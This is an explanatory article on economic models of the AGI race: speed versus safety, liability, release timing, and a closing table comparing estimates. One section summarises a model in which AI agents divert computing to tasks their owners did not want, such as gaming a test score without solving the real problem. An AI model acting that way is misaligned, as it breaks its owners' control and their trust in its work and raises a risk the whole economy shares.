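Safety risk could matter far more than electricity, and companies' total spending may not reveal it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

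If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. From society's standpoint, the firms invest too much in speed and too little in safety, even though total spending has not changed.

The model also explains why a firm might race to build something it expects to make it worse off. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains $100 billion if all goes well. There is also a 25 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $80 billion, whether or not it took part. With n equally strong firms, and ignoring their spending, each firm's expected payoff is

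0.75 × 100/n − 0.25 × 80 = 75/n − 20

Each firm expects to gain $5 billion if three firms race, but to lose $5 billion if five do. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that drops out while the others continue expects to lose $20 billion, so they all keep racing. The critical number in this example lies between three and four firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size when firms also choose how much to spend on safety.

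Policy can backfire on either side of that size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda said that the best policy may combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A firm that can credibly promise to go slowly may also persuade its rivals to slow down.

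*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that the race will stop only if firms have to bear the cost of ruin, and derives how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again. The kind of liability matters in the five-firm example because the firms already expect to suffer in a catastrophe, whether or not they drop out. A penalty of more than $300 billion that fell only on the firm that caused the catastrophe would make them drop out. That threat may not be credible, because the catastrophe could leave the firm unable to pay.

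Even a small increase in the risk of catastrophe could also reverse the earlier case for spending $1 trillion to bring forward a $20 trillion gain. If a catastrophe would cost $2,000 trillion, the net gain of $19 trillion disappears once hurrying raises the chance of one by about 1 percentage point. Nobody can measure such a change precisely, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the spending produces a net gain or a net loss.

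### Releasing AI too early or too late

Choi and colleagues study when firms release AI rather than how much they spend. Two firms can each release a system now, or test it privately and decide later. An unsafe system harms society, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. Releasing early wins a larger market share and reveals whether the system is safe.

Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and private testing would show for certain whether it is. In the first period, an early release earns $5 billion if the system is safe and costs $30 billion in liability if it is not, an average loss of $2 billion. If the system is safe, the firms share another $20 billion in the second period. They split it equally if they released at the same time. Otherwise, the early firm gets $14 billion and the late one $6 billion. The table shows one firm's expected profit.

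| Billions of dollars | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 8 | 4.8 |
| Firm releases early | 9.2 | 6 |

Each firm makes more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early and make $6 billion each instead of the $8 billion each they would have made by both waiting. Choi and colleagues find that such a race is more likely when being first is worth more, or when the firms' systems resemble each other and so tend to be safe or unsafe together.

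Competition can also cause delay. If testing reveals little and the two systems are very similar, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from what happens. Too few firms then enter, even when their combined profit would be higher if both did. In the model, firms race when the chance that the technology is unsafe is low, too few enter when it is higher, and none wants to release early when it is very high.

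Liability can correct a single firm's incentives if

(total harm − firm's liability) / firm's liability = users' benefit / firm's profit

If a firm collects 40 percent of the benefit as profit, it should pay for 40 percent of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, because it collects less than half the benefit. Even with the right liability, two competing firms may release too early to gain market share.

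### AI agents that waste computing

The newest of these models, from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), gives another reason why companies might install too much computing. It assumes that companies let AI agents decide how to use their computing. An agent may divert some of it to a task its owner did not want, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the real problem. The risk of a loss that hits the whole economy rises with the total amount of computing that agents divert.

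Each company takes that risk as given when it decides how much computing to buy. In an economy with one sector, companies can therefore buy too much, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. Shifting some money from computing to checking what agents do could also help.

With two sectors, companies can instead invest too little. In Pinter's example, more AI capacity for making consumer devices leaves software relatively scarce. Software becomes more expensive, so the agents that produce it have more reason to do useful work. Diversion falls overall, which means companies were underinvesting in the device sector. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible inputs to the one-sector version, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. These answers are informed guesses rather than measurements, so Pinter's model shows a possible harm but not that it is large.

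### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Sign | Size | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI investment race* | Over-investment | About 1.5 times the efficient level, or three times with less elastic demand | Firms compete for a few dominant positions. |
| Net economic surplus (BIS) | Can turn negative | Depends on total investment and the scenario | Users' gains do not count. |
| Bloom and colleagues | Under-investment in research | Yearly social return of 55 percent, against 21 percent for the firm | AI research spills over like other research. |
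| Lucking and colleagues | Under-investment in research | 58 percent, against 14 percent | Same as above. |
| Jones and Summers | Large average benefits from research | About $13 per dollar before adjustments | Research causes all growth in output per person. |
| GATE | Under-investment | Optimal investment many times the level when the model came out | Enough computing automates nearly all work. |
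| Collis and Brynjolfsson | Large benefits to users | $97 billion in the United States in 2024 | Survey answers reflect real value, and new data centres add similar value. |
| Climate damage from gas power | Over-investment | About 7 percent of a data centre's yearly cost | Each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage. |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Too much speed, too little safety | No estimate | Safety work slows a firm down, and being first is very valuable. |
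| Choi and colleagues | Release too early or too late | No estimate | Being first wins market share, and firms' risks are related. |
| Pinter | Over-investment with one sector, possible under-investment with two | No estimate | Diverted computing raises a risk that everyone shares. |
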